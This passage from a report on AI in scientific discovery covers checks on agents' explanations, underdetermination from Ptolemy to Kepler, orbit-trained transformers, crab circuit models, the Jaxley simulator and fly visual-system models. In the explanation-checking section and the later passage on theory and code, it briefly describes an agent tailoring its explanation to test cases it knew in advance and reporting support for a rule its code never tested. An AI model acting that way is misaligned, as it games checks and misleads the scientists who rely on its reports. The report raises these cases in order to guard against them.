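The method also has a gap, because the novice can predict very well from a message that explains nothing. Suppose an agent told the novice only that dugongs are 2.19 metres long at five and 2.44 at ten. The novice could draw a straight line between the two and put a seven-year-old at 2.29 metres, only 2 centimetres below the curve. The length limit rules out long tables, but it would allow one this short. The novice may also know something about dugongs already, so a good score need not come from the explanation. Gandhi and colleagues ran the agents both with and without background information in the prompt, which helps to show how much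 depends on it.

### Checking an explanation against the simulator

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. An agent that has fitted the dugong curve might summarise it as "Dugongs grow until they are about 15 and then stay at 2.65 metres." This doesn't match what the equation gives, but the error is easy to miss because the sentence sounds plausible and 2.65 does appear in the equation.

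To test an explanation, someone who has seen only that explanation writes down predictions, and someone else runs the simulator for the same cases. A reader of the sentence above would predict a length of 2.65 metres at both 15 and 20 years of age, but the simulator gives 2.55 and 2.60. Measuring a few real dugongs would probably not reveal the error, because individuals vary by about 10 centimetres. The simulator can run without that variation, so the error is easy to see.

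The reader can be a person or a separate AI model, but must not see the equation or the data. Someone other than the agent should choose the cases after the explanation is written, and include some that the agent had no reason to expect. If the agent knows the cases beforehand, it can write an explanation that works only for them.

Testing an explanation of a mechanism requires a different kind of case, one in which part of the scientific model is missing. Suppose an agent explains that impulses slow down during a long stimulus because of the M-type current, which ModelSMC added to the nerve cell simulator. A reader would then predict that the impulses won't slow down without that current, and can test this by setting its conductance to zero and running the simulator again. If the impulses still slow down, the explanation may be wrong, or a second current may also be able to slow them. Removing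 the second current alone, and then both together, would show which.

This check can't catch errors in the scientific model itself. "A newborn dugong is 1.68 metres long" would pass perfectly.

Explanations also need something to be compared with. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it ran so many tests. If a scan has 10,000 points and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem active even in a dead brain, unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

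Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on the inner workings of AI models has the same problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against definite alternatives. They also point out that some questions about a network may not have identifiable answers. The two forms of the dugong equation are a small example.

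Their argument is about neural networks, but the same control is easy to use here. A scientist could shuffle the ages and lengths of the dugongs, let the agent fit an equation to the result, and ask for an explanation. If the agent explains that equation just as confidently in terms of metabolism, its confidence is no evidence that its explanation of the real data is right. Another easy test would be to ask several agents to explain the same equation independently. Neuroscientists learned to be wary of relying on a single analysis when different research groups studied the same brain scans, with the same question, and got different results.

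### Results that nobody understands

If the interpretation fails altogether, a scientist is left with a program that predicts well but that nobody can explain. Malone (2026), in the *Physics World* feature *AI's black box problem*, discusses the case where AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". The difference between "can't" and "don't" is important because an answer that nobody understands today may become clear with more work.

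This happened with a detector for gravitational waves. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design than the existing ones, and that nobody understands why it works. That was true at first, but after months of effort, the physicists traced one unfamiliar feature, an extra ring three kilometres long in which the light circulates, to what was probably an old theoretical idea from Russia for reducing quantum noise, which no one had ever built. Even before that, they had good reason to take the design seriously because they could calculate its sensitivity from the known physics of light.

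With proteins, understanding has not followed in the same way. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate when biologists compare them with data. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next prediction. He treats whether AI gives people understanding as a separate question from whether it gives them knowledge. On that view, a biologist can know a protein's shape from AlphaFold without knowing why it folds that way.

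Mathematics has an even clearer example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a system of some 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that machines can verify. About two weeks later, Schneider (2026), a climate scientist at Caltech, wrote in *Headlines and inside stories* that mathematicians were still working to understand the proof. Because a computer had checked it, they could be confident that the theorem was true before they understood why.

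Some people say science will have to rely on black boxes, AI models whose workings nobody can follow. According to Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator*, reasoning is enough in fields with plenty of theory, such as physics, but scientists need AI models that learn directly from data where theory is lacking, as in much of biology.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees. In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she argues that we don't need black boxes. A Rashomon set contains all the predictors that fit the data about equally well, and Rudin argues that a large set probably includes one simple enough to read. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict who will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. She also objects to writing explanations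 for black boxes afterwards, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases.

Both sides have good examples, but from different kinds of problem. Rudin's rules work on a table with a few meaningful columns. No one has found three rules for the shape of a protein despite decades of trying, which is some evidence that no short description exists. But the tuning curves Harris described came from a living brain, and one extra parameter was enough to improve on the standard formula. So biology is not always too complex for a readable equation, and nobody can tell whether one exists without looking for it.

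It also matters whether someone who doesn't understand a result can check it, and whether people then use it only where the check applies. Lean's check of a proof covers every case of the theorem. Biologists' tests of AlphaFold cover only the kinds of protein they tested, so a chemist who designs a very different one has less reason to trust its prediction. The dugong equation is accurate to about 10 centimetres from age one, but it is off by half a metre at birth. Someone who knows why an equation works is more likely to see where it will stop working.

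A black box can still help someone who wants a mechanism. If a neural network accounts for 90 percent of the variation in a set of recordings and the best readable equation accounts for 60 percent, the data contain a regularity that the equation doesn't capture. If both account for 60 percent, the rest may be noise, and a longer equation is probably not worth looking for.

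## Why matching observations is not yet a discovery

In Darth Sahara's account, Macke and colleagues hold that even an exact match with observations does not prove that a model describes the real mechanism. Scientists also have to compare rival explanations and determine which properties of the system the experiments confirm.

According to the article's subheading, such a match is not yet enough for a real scientific discovery. This claim is broader than the post's, which concerns only mechanisms. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 by noticing a point of light that moved among the stars, and he needed no new mechanism to do it. The subheading's claim therefore depends on the extra assumption that a discovery has to identify a mechanism.

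### The argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A finite set of data fits several different scientific models.
2. Scientific models that agree on the data can disagree about what happens after an intervention or under new conditions.
3. A discovery identifies the mechanism at work.
4. So a fit alone does not establish a discovery.

Philosophers call the situation in step 1 underdetermination, and a weak form of it is easy to prove. Suppose someone has timed a ball falling from 10, 20 and 50 metres, and a formula T(h) matches all three times. Then this formula matches them too, whatever the value of c:

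T(h) + c · (h − 10) · (h − 20) · (h − 50)

The added term is zero at exactly the three measured heights. At 30 metres, with c = 0.0001, it shortens the fall by 0.4 seconds. No physicist would take the new formula seriously, because nothing about a falling ball could produce such a term. The competing formulas that matter in practice are those a specialist could believe, like the two drag laws that both fit a single stopwatch reading. Whether such formulas exist varies from field to field, and no general proof settles the question.

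A barometer shows how models that fit the same observations can disagree about interventions. Its needle drops before a storm. In one scientific model, low air pressure causes both the drop and the storm. In another, the drop causes the storm. Both fit any number of weather records, but only in the second would pushing the needle down by hand cause a storm. Some rival models do agree about everything, such as a universe at rest and one drifting at a constant speed in Newton's mechanics. Such cases do little to weaken the argument, because no possible experiment could tell the two apart.

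The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a discovery identifies a mechanism. Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses was a great discovery, though he did not know the correct cause. Biologists can also establish that something exists before anyone knows how it works. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it announced a "Claude-led" discovery of an enzyme system, and Hunt (2026) covered the dispute about it in *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*. Sometimes it may be unreasonable to require a mechanism. According to The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and neuroscientists may need to rethink what it means to understand them.

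There may also be more than one right answer. *Model Pluralism* (Veit, 2026) rejects the common view that a variety of models is a sign of an immature science, which will eventually reduce them all to a single master model. An engineer designing a pipe treats water as a continuous fluid, a chemist treats it as molecules, and neither is wrong. Still, accepting different models for different purposes doesn't mean accepting every model that fits. If the engineer's equations give the wrong flow when the pipe narrows, they are wrong for the engineer's purpose.

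The argument works for discoveries of mechanisms, which is all that Macke and colleagues need. The subheading is too broad if read as a claim about every scientific discovery.

### Circles and ellipses

Around the year 150, the astronomer Ptolemy described the planets as moving on small circles, called epicycles, whose centres travel along larger circles around the Earth. In 1609 Kepler put the planets on ellipses around the Sun. The two mechanisms have little in common, yet they give similar positions for the planets in the sky.

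An astronomer on Earth sees only the direction of Mars, not its distance. On a map, an arrow from the Earth to the Sun followed by one from the Sun to Mars leads from the Earth to Mars, and drawing the two arrows in the opposite order leads to the same place. Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to the arrow from the Sun to Mars, and his epicycle to the arrow from the Earth to the Sun. For Mars he gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 and the large circle a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The Earth's average distance from the Sun is 0.656 times that of Mars. Ptolemy had measured the relative size of the two orbits very well, even though his model had the wrong mechanism.

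His method could also accommodate almost any correction. By adding more circles, an astronomer can match any repeating path, much as a synthesizer can build any repeating sound from pure tones. Because the method is so flexible, its match with the planets' paths is only weak evidence for it.

Kepler almost settled for a wrong model that fitted his data. The measurements he used, made by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. Kepler's first orbit for Mars was a circle with the Sun off-centre. When Mars was opposite the Sun in the sky, this orbit gave its direction to within about 2 arcminutes, as good a fit as the data allowed. Kepler then used other observations to work out how far Mars was from the Sun, and found that the circle gave the wrong distances. When he moved its centre to correct them, the directions were off by up to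 8 arcminutes. He eventually replaced the circle with an ellipse.

Kepler's tables of 1627 predicted the planets' positions far better than Ptolemy's, so fit did eventually count against Ptolemy's system. But it could not show that the Earth moves. In Tycho's system, the planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits the Earth. With Kepler's ellipses added, it gives exactly the same directions for every planet as Kepler's system.

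Telling the systems apart took new kinds of observation. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so people on Earth should never see more than a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw it almost full through his telescope. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came only in the 1720s, when James Bradley found that the stars appear to shift slightly over the year because of that motion.

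### A transformer trained on orbits

Kepler could predict orbits but could not say why they were ellipses or apply his laws to anything else. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to more than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits would also learn such a law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets either every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens. For solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more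 than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

Next, they gave the network a little training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law for the force is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should pick this up from a few examples. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the network's other predictions were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used PySR, the symbolic regression program, to look for a formula behind the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

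F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

This formula doesn't include distance. It predicts the same pull on a planet moved twice as far from its sun, when the true pull would be a quarter as strong. For comparison, the researchers trained a second program that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered the correct law from that program's predictions every time.

A similar test with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only as much as they need to make their predictions. When a network trained on lists of moves had to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

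However, the force test is harder than it looks, because an orbit reveals almost nothing about a planet's mass. A light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from a sun follow practically the same orbit. Since the force is proportional to the planet's mass, even a network that had learned Newton's laws could not have calculated the force reliably. This may explain some of the odd formulas across thousands of solar systems. It is a weaker explanation for the results in our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same throughout.

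In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a different reason for the failure. A network that receives positions as numbered bins starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, and the network in the 2025 study had only partly learned this layout. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

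With 100 positions, the network learned something like Kepler's account. Its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² for the force was about 0.9. With only two positions, the network learned something like Newton's account, and the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough for Newton's account because, over a short time step Δt,

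next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

For example, suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull there is also 1. With a time step of 0.2, its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without the acceleration, the formula gives (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives the correct position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions has to compute the pull or something equivalent to it, but one given a hundred can continue the curve without doing so.

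The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than it affects a force calculated from two. Anyone who chose between the two networks by the accuracy of their predictions would have picked the one with the worse account of the force.

Liu and colleagues also relied on knowledge that a discoverer would not have. They chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation, and they found the force inside the network because they were looking for it. The network did not write out a law. Their suggestion that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations is speculation.

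### One rhythm, many circuits

Astronomers had one solar system and could hope for one right answer. With nerve cells, a single right answer may not exist.

In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the pyloric network, the rhythmic crab circuit on which Macke's group later tested its methods, varying the properties of its three simulated cells and the strengths of the connections between them. Several hundred thousand versions, with widely different settings, produced a rhythm like those measured in real animals. All the versions used the same equations, so strictly speaking this is a problem of identifiability within one scientific model. But two settings can amount to two mechanisms if one circuit relies heavily on a current that the other barely uses.

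Later work confirms the pattern. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of simpler simulated circuits. The cells start and stop firing in the same order in every circuit, yet seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of the values allowed. The rhythm does constrain some parameters more than others, though. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that changing the connections disturbs the rhythm less than changing the cells themselves.

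Circuits that match at one temperature may not match at another. When a crab warms up by 15 degrees, its rhythm becomes two to three times faster, but the cells keep firing in the same order. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reports an attempt to reproduce this in simulations. The attempt started with 36 circuits that had the same type of rhythm at 10°C, about one cycle per second. Each had 31 conductances, and the simulation needed another 24 numbers to describe how strongly different processes respond to warmth. A computer search found values that preserved the rhythm as the temperature rose. But a recording made at 10°C contains no information about those 24 numbers, so a simulator can match it perfectly and still make no prediction for 25°C until someone sets them.

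Real crabs differ in the same way. Measured conductances vary two- to fourfold between healthy animals whose rhythms look alike. In 2012, Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues reported that the timing of the rhythm varied more from crab to crab above 23°C than at moderate temperatures. The correct description of the species is therefore a range of settings, and an AI system that reported a single best combination would be wrong about most crabs.

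### Prediction, simplicity and more data

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for putting prediction first. *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (Recht, 2026) revisits it 25 years later. Breiman contrasted statisticians who assume a particular process produced their data with those who treat the process as unknown and look for accurate predictions. He thought his colleagues had reached questionable conclusions by relying almost entirely on assumed processes. Most of his consulting projects called for predictions, such as the next day's ozone level, the class of a submarine from its sonar echo, or the toxicity of a chemical. In such projects, a made-up mechanism can do harm without improving the predictions. The orbit experiments support his view, since the network with the worse account of the force predicted better.

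Breiman was right about jobs like these. An ozone forecast is all that a person with asthma needs to decide whether to stay indoors. But a city that wants less ozone has to know what will happen if it reduces traffic. For years, ozone in Los Angeles was higher at weekends, when there were fewer lorries on the road, partly because the nitrogen oxides in exhaust also destroy ozone. Predicting the effect of a traffic ban means predicting a situation that is not in the records, so even someone who cares only about prediction will sometimes need a mechanism or an experiment. In a similar example from Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, a program trained on electrical and magnetic measurements might have predicted them all perfectly without ever finding radio.

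Choosing the simplest model that fits does not always resolve underdetermination. Bayes' rule automatically favors the simpler model when the other has more adjustable parameters than it needs, but the two drag laws for the falling ball have one each. If anything, drag proportional to speed is simpler than drag proportional to speed squared, and it is the wrong law for a table-tennis ball.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a better argument for simplicity. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium current better than the fourth, but that the improvement was not worth the complication. They suspected that several charged particles have to move before a channel opens. Decades later, Darth Sahara recounts, researchers found that a related potassium channel consists of four identical protein parts around a central pore, so the simpler choice had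 led to the right number. The same equations also make the simpler assumption that the sodium channel shuts during an impulse independently of its opening, but experiments in the 1970s showed that this was wrong. Simplicity is a sensible way to decide which model to test first, but that model still has to be tested.

The best reply is that enough varied data will solve the problem. Step 1 of the argument is about a fixed set of data, and scientists can always collect more. Galileo, Bradley and Kepler all settled questions this way.

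Variety in the data matters more than quantity. One drop from fifty metres can separate the two drag laws when a thousand more from ten metres cannot. Likewise, Vafa and colleagues' network did not learn a law of force from 20 billion tokens of orbits. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example of an AI model that predicts rainfall very accurately because it has learned the seasonal cycles in its training data, but fails when the climate shifts. More years of data from the old climate would not have helped, and nobody can collect data from the new one in advance.

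So varied data can solve the problem, but someone has to work out which variation would separate the rival models and be able to produce it. That means designing an experiment, which goes beyond fitting a model to data.

### What would count as more than a fit

A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the theory were wrong. By the 1840s, astronomers had long known that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about once in 180 tries. By Bayes' rule, this success multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by about 180, compared with a rival that doesn't predict where the planet is.

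Le Verrier later used the same reasoning on a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet close to the Sun, which astronomers called Vulcan. It would have explained the discrepancy, but nobody found it. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Neptune and Vulcan each fitted the data that had suggested them, and astronomers could learn which one existed only by searching for them.

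An intervention changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Hodgkin and Huxley had split the current across the nerve cell's membrane into separate sodium and potassium currents, largely by calculation. In the 1960s, physiologists found that a pufferfish poison stops the sodium current and barely affects the potassium current, which showed that the two are separate in the cell as well as in the equations. ModelSMC's finding that the nerve cell simulator lacked an M-type current has not been tested this way, since it rests on existing recordings. A physiologist could block that current with a drug in the same kind of cell and see whether the cell's firing still slows down.

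A third kind of evidence is that a model works under new conditions. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a ball at a window, so by Newton's law its acceleration should be 9.81 divided by 60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of its orbit give the same figure. Hodgkin and Huxley set their parameters using membrane held at fixed voltages, where no impulse travels. With those parameters, they calculated that an impulse should move along the nerve at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Even so, they warned that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. The tuning-curve equation that Harris described, which came from an AI system, passed this kind of test when it correctly predicted the activity of a whole population from the responses of single cells.

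These tests are expensive in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. A biomedical experiment is slow and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a program can check a candidate solution immediately at almost no cost. ModelSMC wrote far more candidate programs for the nerve cell than any laboratory would test one by one.

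Macke and colleagues' proposal to keep a set of models and trust the predictions they share is therefore appealing. But agreement among the models is weak evidence if they are too similar. Around 1500, every planetary theory in common use in Europe had the Earth standing still, and their agreement was not evidence that it did. Similarly, if one language model wrote all the candidate models, they may share an error. It would be safer to use candidates from several AI models, plus a few from people who disagree with one another.

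### The easy problem and the hard problem

In all of these cases, someone had already decided what to explain and in what terms. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, the psychologists Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman argue that making those decisions is the harder part of science. Their "easy problem" begins once a scientist has specified an input, an output and a way to measure errors, such as a protein's sequence, its shape, and the distance between predicted and true positions. Solving it can still take years of engineering. The "hard problem" is to come up with such a problem, which means deciding which phenomena belong together and which constraints a theory has to respect, and often revising both along the way.

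Their first example is oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that heated metals give off a substance called phlogiston, but lead gets heavier when heated. A program called STAHLp later "discovered" oxygen from two statements: that mercury consists of its calx (the powder left after heating) and phlogiston, and that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together they imply that the calx contains itself, and the program fixed the contradiction by adding the gas to the first statement.

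Antoine Lavoisier's achievement was to work out what had to be measured and what the measurements had to satisfy. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, so they weighed solids and liquids but not the air around them. Lavoisier decided that air counted, developed equipment to measure it, and required the weights before and after a reaction to balance. Some defenders of phlogiston also accounted for the measured weights, by giving phlogiston a negative weight. A program that had phlogiston among its building blocks and was free to adjust phlogiston's weight could have found the same fit.

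Battleday and Gershman make a similar point about AI Feynman, a program that recovers laws of physics from tables. For gravity, the program is given nine input columns: two masses, six coordinates and Newton's constant. Newton had to decide for himself that nothing else mattered. Battleday and Gershman also know of no program that imitates James Clerk Maxwell's route to the electromagnetic field. Maxwell began with only part of the evidence, pictured magnetism as spinning vortices, and added small wheels between them to stop them rubbing together. The wheels then gave him a way to describe electric current, and he extended the picture to static electricity and light.

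In 2024, they thought that even the modest problems graduate students set themselves were out of reach for AI. Progress since then has been fast, but much of it has been on what they call the easy problem. AI systems have proved famous theorems, for example, but mathematicians had already stated them. Schwartz's work with Claude is mixed evidence. He made progress when he stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems that suited it, so Claude helped choose the problems, but specialists still had to steer it towards questions that mattered. In their December survey, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect the framing of problems to remain a central job for people.

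The story of oxygen doesn't rule out an agent doing this. An agent with access to a laboratory might notice that the weights don't balance and ask for the air to be weighed. Benchmarks can't easily show whether it would, because whoever writes the task has already chosen the problem.

### What else scientific models do

In *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, Guest, Martin and van Rooij (2026) object to treating a scientific model as something that just fits or fails to fit, as this report has done so far. In their view, a model in cognitive science connects theory to data and back again, which makes it more than a container for observations and gives it value far beyond the numbers it predicts. In *Models*, Guest (2026) takes this idea from Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison's 1999 book *Models as Mediators*.

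A statistical summary of the rat's choices between two ports might state that the rat repeats a rewarded choice 68 percent of the time. If the summary fails, the only fix is a new percentage. The theory that animals learn from surprises doesn't predict such a number by itself, but the learning rule turns the theory into a calculation that does. When the calculation fails, a psychologist can ask which part of the theory is at fault.

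Some models are useful without fitting any data. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a simulated town can become sharply segregated even if every resident would be content in a mixed neighbourhood and wants only to avoid being in a small minority. Segregation alone is therefore not evidence of strong prejudice, because much milder preferences can produce it too. Schelling's model did not reproduce any particular city, but it added a rival explanation, a contribution that a search for the best fit would not reward.

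Chuang and Guest (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Success*, list several possible explanations for the same good fit. The model may be faithful to the theory, or it may be so flexible that it would fit almost anything. The measurements may not capture what the theory is about, or the code may compute something other than what its author intended. They therefore examine three links separately: from theory to model, from model to code, and from model to phenomenon. If something is lost at an early link, a good result at a later one cannot restore it.

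The link between theory and code needs particular attention when an agent writes the program. Suppose the agent describes a rule in which the rat updates only the port it chose, but a mistake in the program also slightly lowers the other port's value each time. Because animals do forget, that mistake could improve the fit, which would make it harder to notice. The agent would then report strong support for a rule that the program never tested. Someone has to check that the code implements the rule before the fit can count for or against it.

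## Models of cells and brains that span several scales

Macke and colleagues end their post with systems much larger than a single nerve cell or a three-cell crab circuit, under the heading "Cells and scales". Their example, in Darth Sahara's account, is the fruit fly brain, whose wiring diagram researchers have already used to build models of activity in the visual system. Because a single correct description of a system this large is so hard to find, Darth Sahara concludes that AI should go beyond quickly finding an equation that fits and help scientists see which explanations survive testing, where uncertainty remains and which experiments would reduce it.

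### Why linking scales is hard

A simulated nerve cell without branches needs about eight parameters. Macke's group has also worked with a simulated branched cell from the cortex, which had 19 parameters at first and 1,390 once every branch could have its own conductances. A network of 2,000 branched cells had 3.2 million. Trying every combination of just two values for each of 1,390 parameters would take about 10⁴¹⁸ simulations.

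The scales also differ in speed. Ion channels react within a fraction of a millisecond, so a simulator may have to take steps of 0.025 milliseconds. Simulating one second then takes 40,000 steps, and simulating a minute of an animal's behaviour takes 2.4 million.

No instrument measures everything in one animal. An electron microscope can map the connections between cells, but only in dead tissue. Electrodes record the voltage of a few living cells precisely, while imaging covers many cells but more slowly. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, describes a similar problem inside cells, where a method can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things at once, but not all three. For example, the best way to study a white blood cell chasing bacteria measures 20,000 variables, but only once, because it kills the cell. Scientists therefore have to combine data from different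 animals. Healthy animals differ, as the crabs did, so a simulator built from averages may not match any of them.

Errors also carry over from one scale to the next. Suppose a cell fires only when its input exceeds 10 units, at a rate proportional to the excess. With an input of 11, the excess is 1. If an error in the model of one channel makes the input 5 percent too low, the excess falls to 0.45 and the simulated cell fires 55 percent too slowly. A second cell that fires only if the first reaches at least half its normal rate then stays silent. With an input of 30, the same error would slow the first cell by only 7.5 percent.

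Someone who fits the whole circuit at once may never notice the mistake, because a stronger connection between the two cells can compensate for it, much as the diners' shares absorbed the hidden service charge. A prediction about a drug that blocks the channel would then probably be wrong.

### A gradient through a simulator

Simulation-based inference treats the simulator as a black box and would need far too many runs for a model with thousands of parameters. In *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025), Macke's group presented a simulator for nerve cells that also calculates how each parameter affects the result.

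The falling ball shows how this works. Writing c for k/m, its simulator repeats one calculation at every time step Δt:

new speed = v + Δt · (g − c·v²)

A small increase in v raises the new speed by (1 − 2cvΔt) times as much, and a small increase in c lowers it by v²Δt times as much. The chain rule from calculus combines these effects over all the steps to give the derivative, the rate at which the final speed changes with c.

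Suppose someone measures a speed of 6.9 metres per second after one second. With c at 0.10, the simulator gives 7.5, and the derivative is −16.6. Raising c by 0.036 should therefore remove the difference of 0.6. With c at 0.136, the simulator gives 6.96, and one more correction brings c to 0.14.

A model with many parameters has one derivative for each, and together these derivatives form the gradient. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch with the data. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, works through the calculation from the last step to the first and finds all the derivatives in one pass.

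Jaxley took 21 seconds on a single graphics processor to simulate 200 milliseconds of activity in a network of 2,000 detailed cells with a million connections. Calculating the gradient for all 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Estimating it by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulator would have taken more than two years.

Gradients don't help when the quantity being matched changes in jumps. For example, the number of impulses in a recording may stay at seven as a parameter rises and then jump to eight, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. In one test, Deistler and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the average and standard deviation of the voltage in two time windows instead.

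Long simulations cause another problem, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. Over 8,000 steps, factors of 1.001 multiply to about 3,000, and factors of 0.999 to about 1/3,000. The gradient can become too large or too small to use. In one application, Deistler and colleagues cut the calculation off every 50 milliseconds, which keeps the gradient stable but ignores slower effects. They fitted recordings of up to one second and expect much longer ones to be difficult.

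Gradient descent can also get stuck at a setting that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Starting from many different settings helps.

### From 19 parameters to 100,000

Deistler and colleagues first tested Jaxley on the branched cell with 19 parameters, using an artificial recording. Gradient descent typically needed nine steps to find a good match. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best settings and alters them at random, needed about as many rounds but ran ten simulations in each.

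The advantage disappeared on real recordings from four cells. Ten short runs of gradient descent roughly matched the firing rate but did not reproduce the way the impulses slowed down. Running 1,000 in parallel gave a close match, but a genetic algorithm on the same kind of hardware did about as well.

Gradients made a much bigger difference with 1,390 parameters. Gradient descent reached a good match within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500. This test used an artificial recording of the voltage in every branch, far more than most laboratories can measure. Even so, the recording constrained some conductances well and others poorly.

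In their largest test, they trained a network with 106,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. It got 94.2 percent right, better than a linear classifier and slightly worse than a small ordinary neural network. The test shows that gradient descent works on biological simulators of this size, but it isn't evidence about how brains read digits.

Researchers are applying the same idea to chemistry inside the cell. The software package *Jaxkineticmodel* uses gradients to fit models of metabolism. It adjusts parameters on a logarithmic scale and uses a solver designed for systems in which some reactions are much faster than others.

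### The fly's visual system

Another way to deal with millions of parameters is to reduce their number. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, including Macke, did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) by using a connectome, a map of the connections between nerve cells. They simulated the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 cells of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

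Without the map, they would have had to estimate well over a million connection strengths. They assumed that all cells of one type behave alike, and that ten synapses between two cells of given types are twice as strong as five. This left 734 parameters: 65 for how quickly the cells react, 65 for their resting voltages and 604 for the strengths of connections between types. (One cell type has two compartments and counts twice.)

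They set these parameters by training the network to estimate motion in clips from the animated film *Sintel*, assuming that the real circuit does a similar job. They used no recordings of nerve cells in this step. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting values, then compared the simulated cells with results from 26 earlier studies.

Some cells in the fly's eye respond more strongly when a spot gets brighter, others when it gets darker. Biologists knew the preference of 32 of the simulated types. The median prediction of the trained versions was right for all 32, and the best single version was right for 30. The network also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in particular directions. With random parameters, the same wiring predicted brightness preferences well but direction preferences poorly, so the training mattered mainly for direction.

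The 50 versions did not all find the same mechanism. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. The versions fell into three groups:

| T4c in the simulated circuit | Average error in estimating motion |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Prefers neither | 5.357 |

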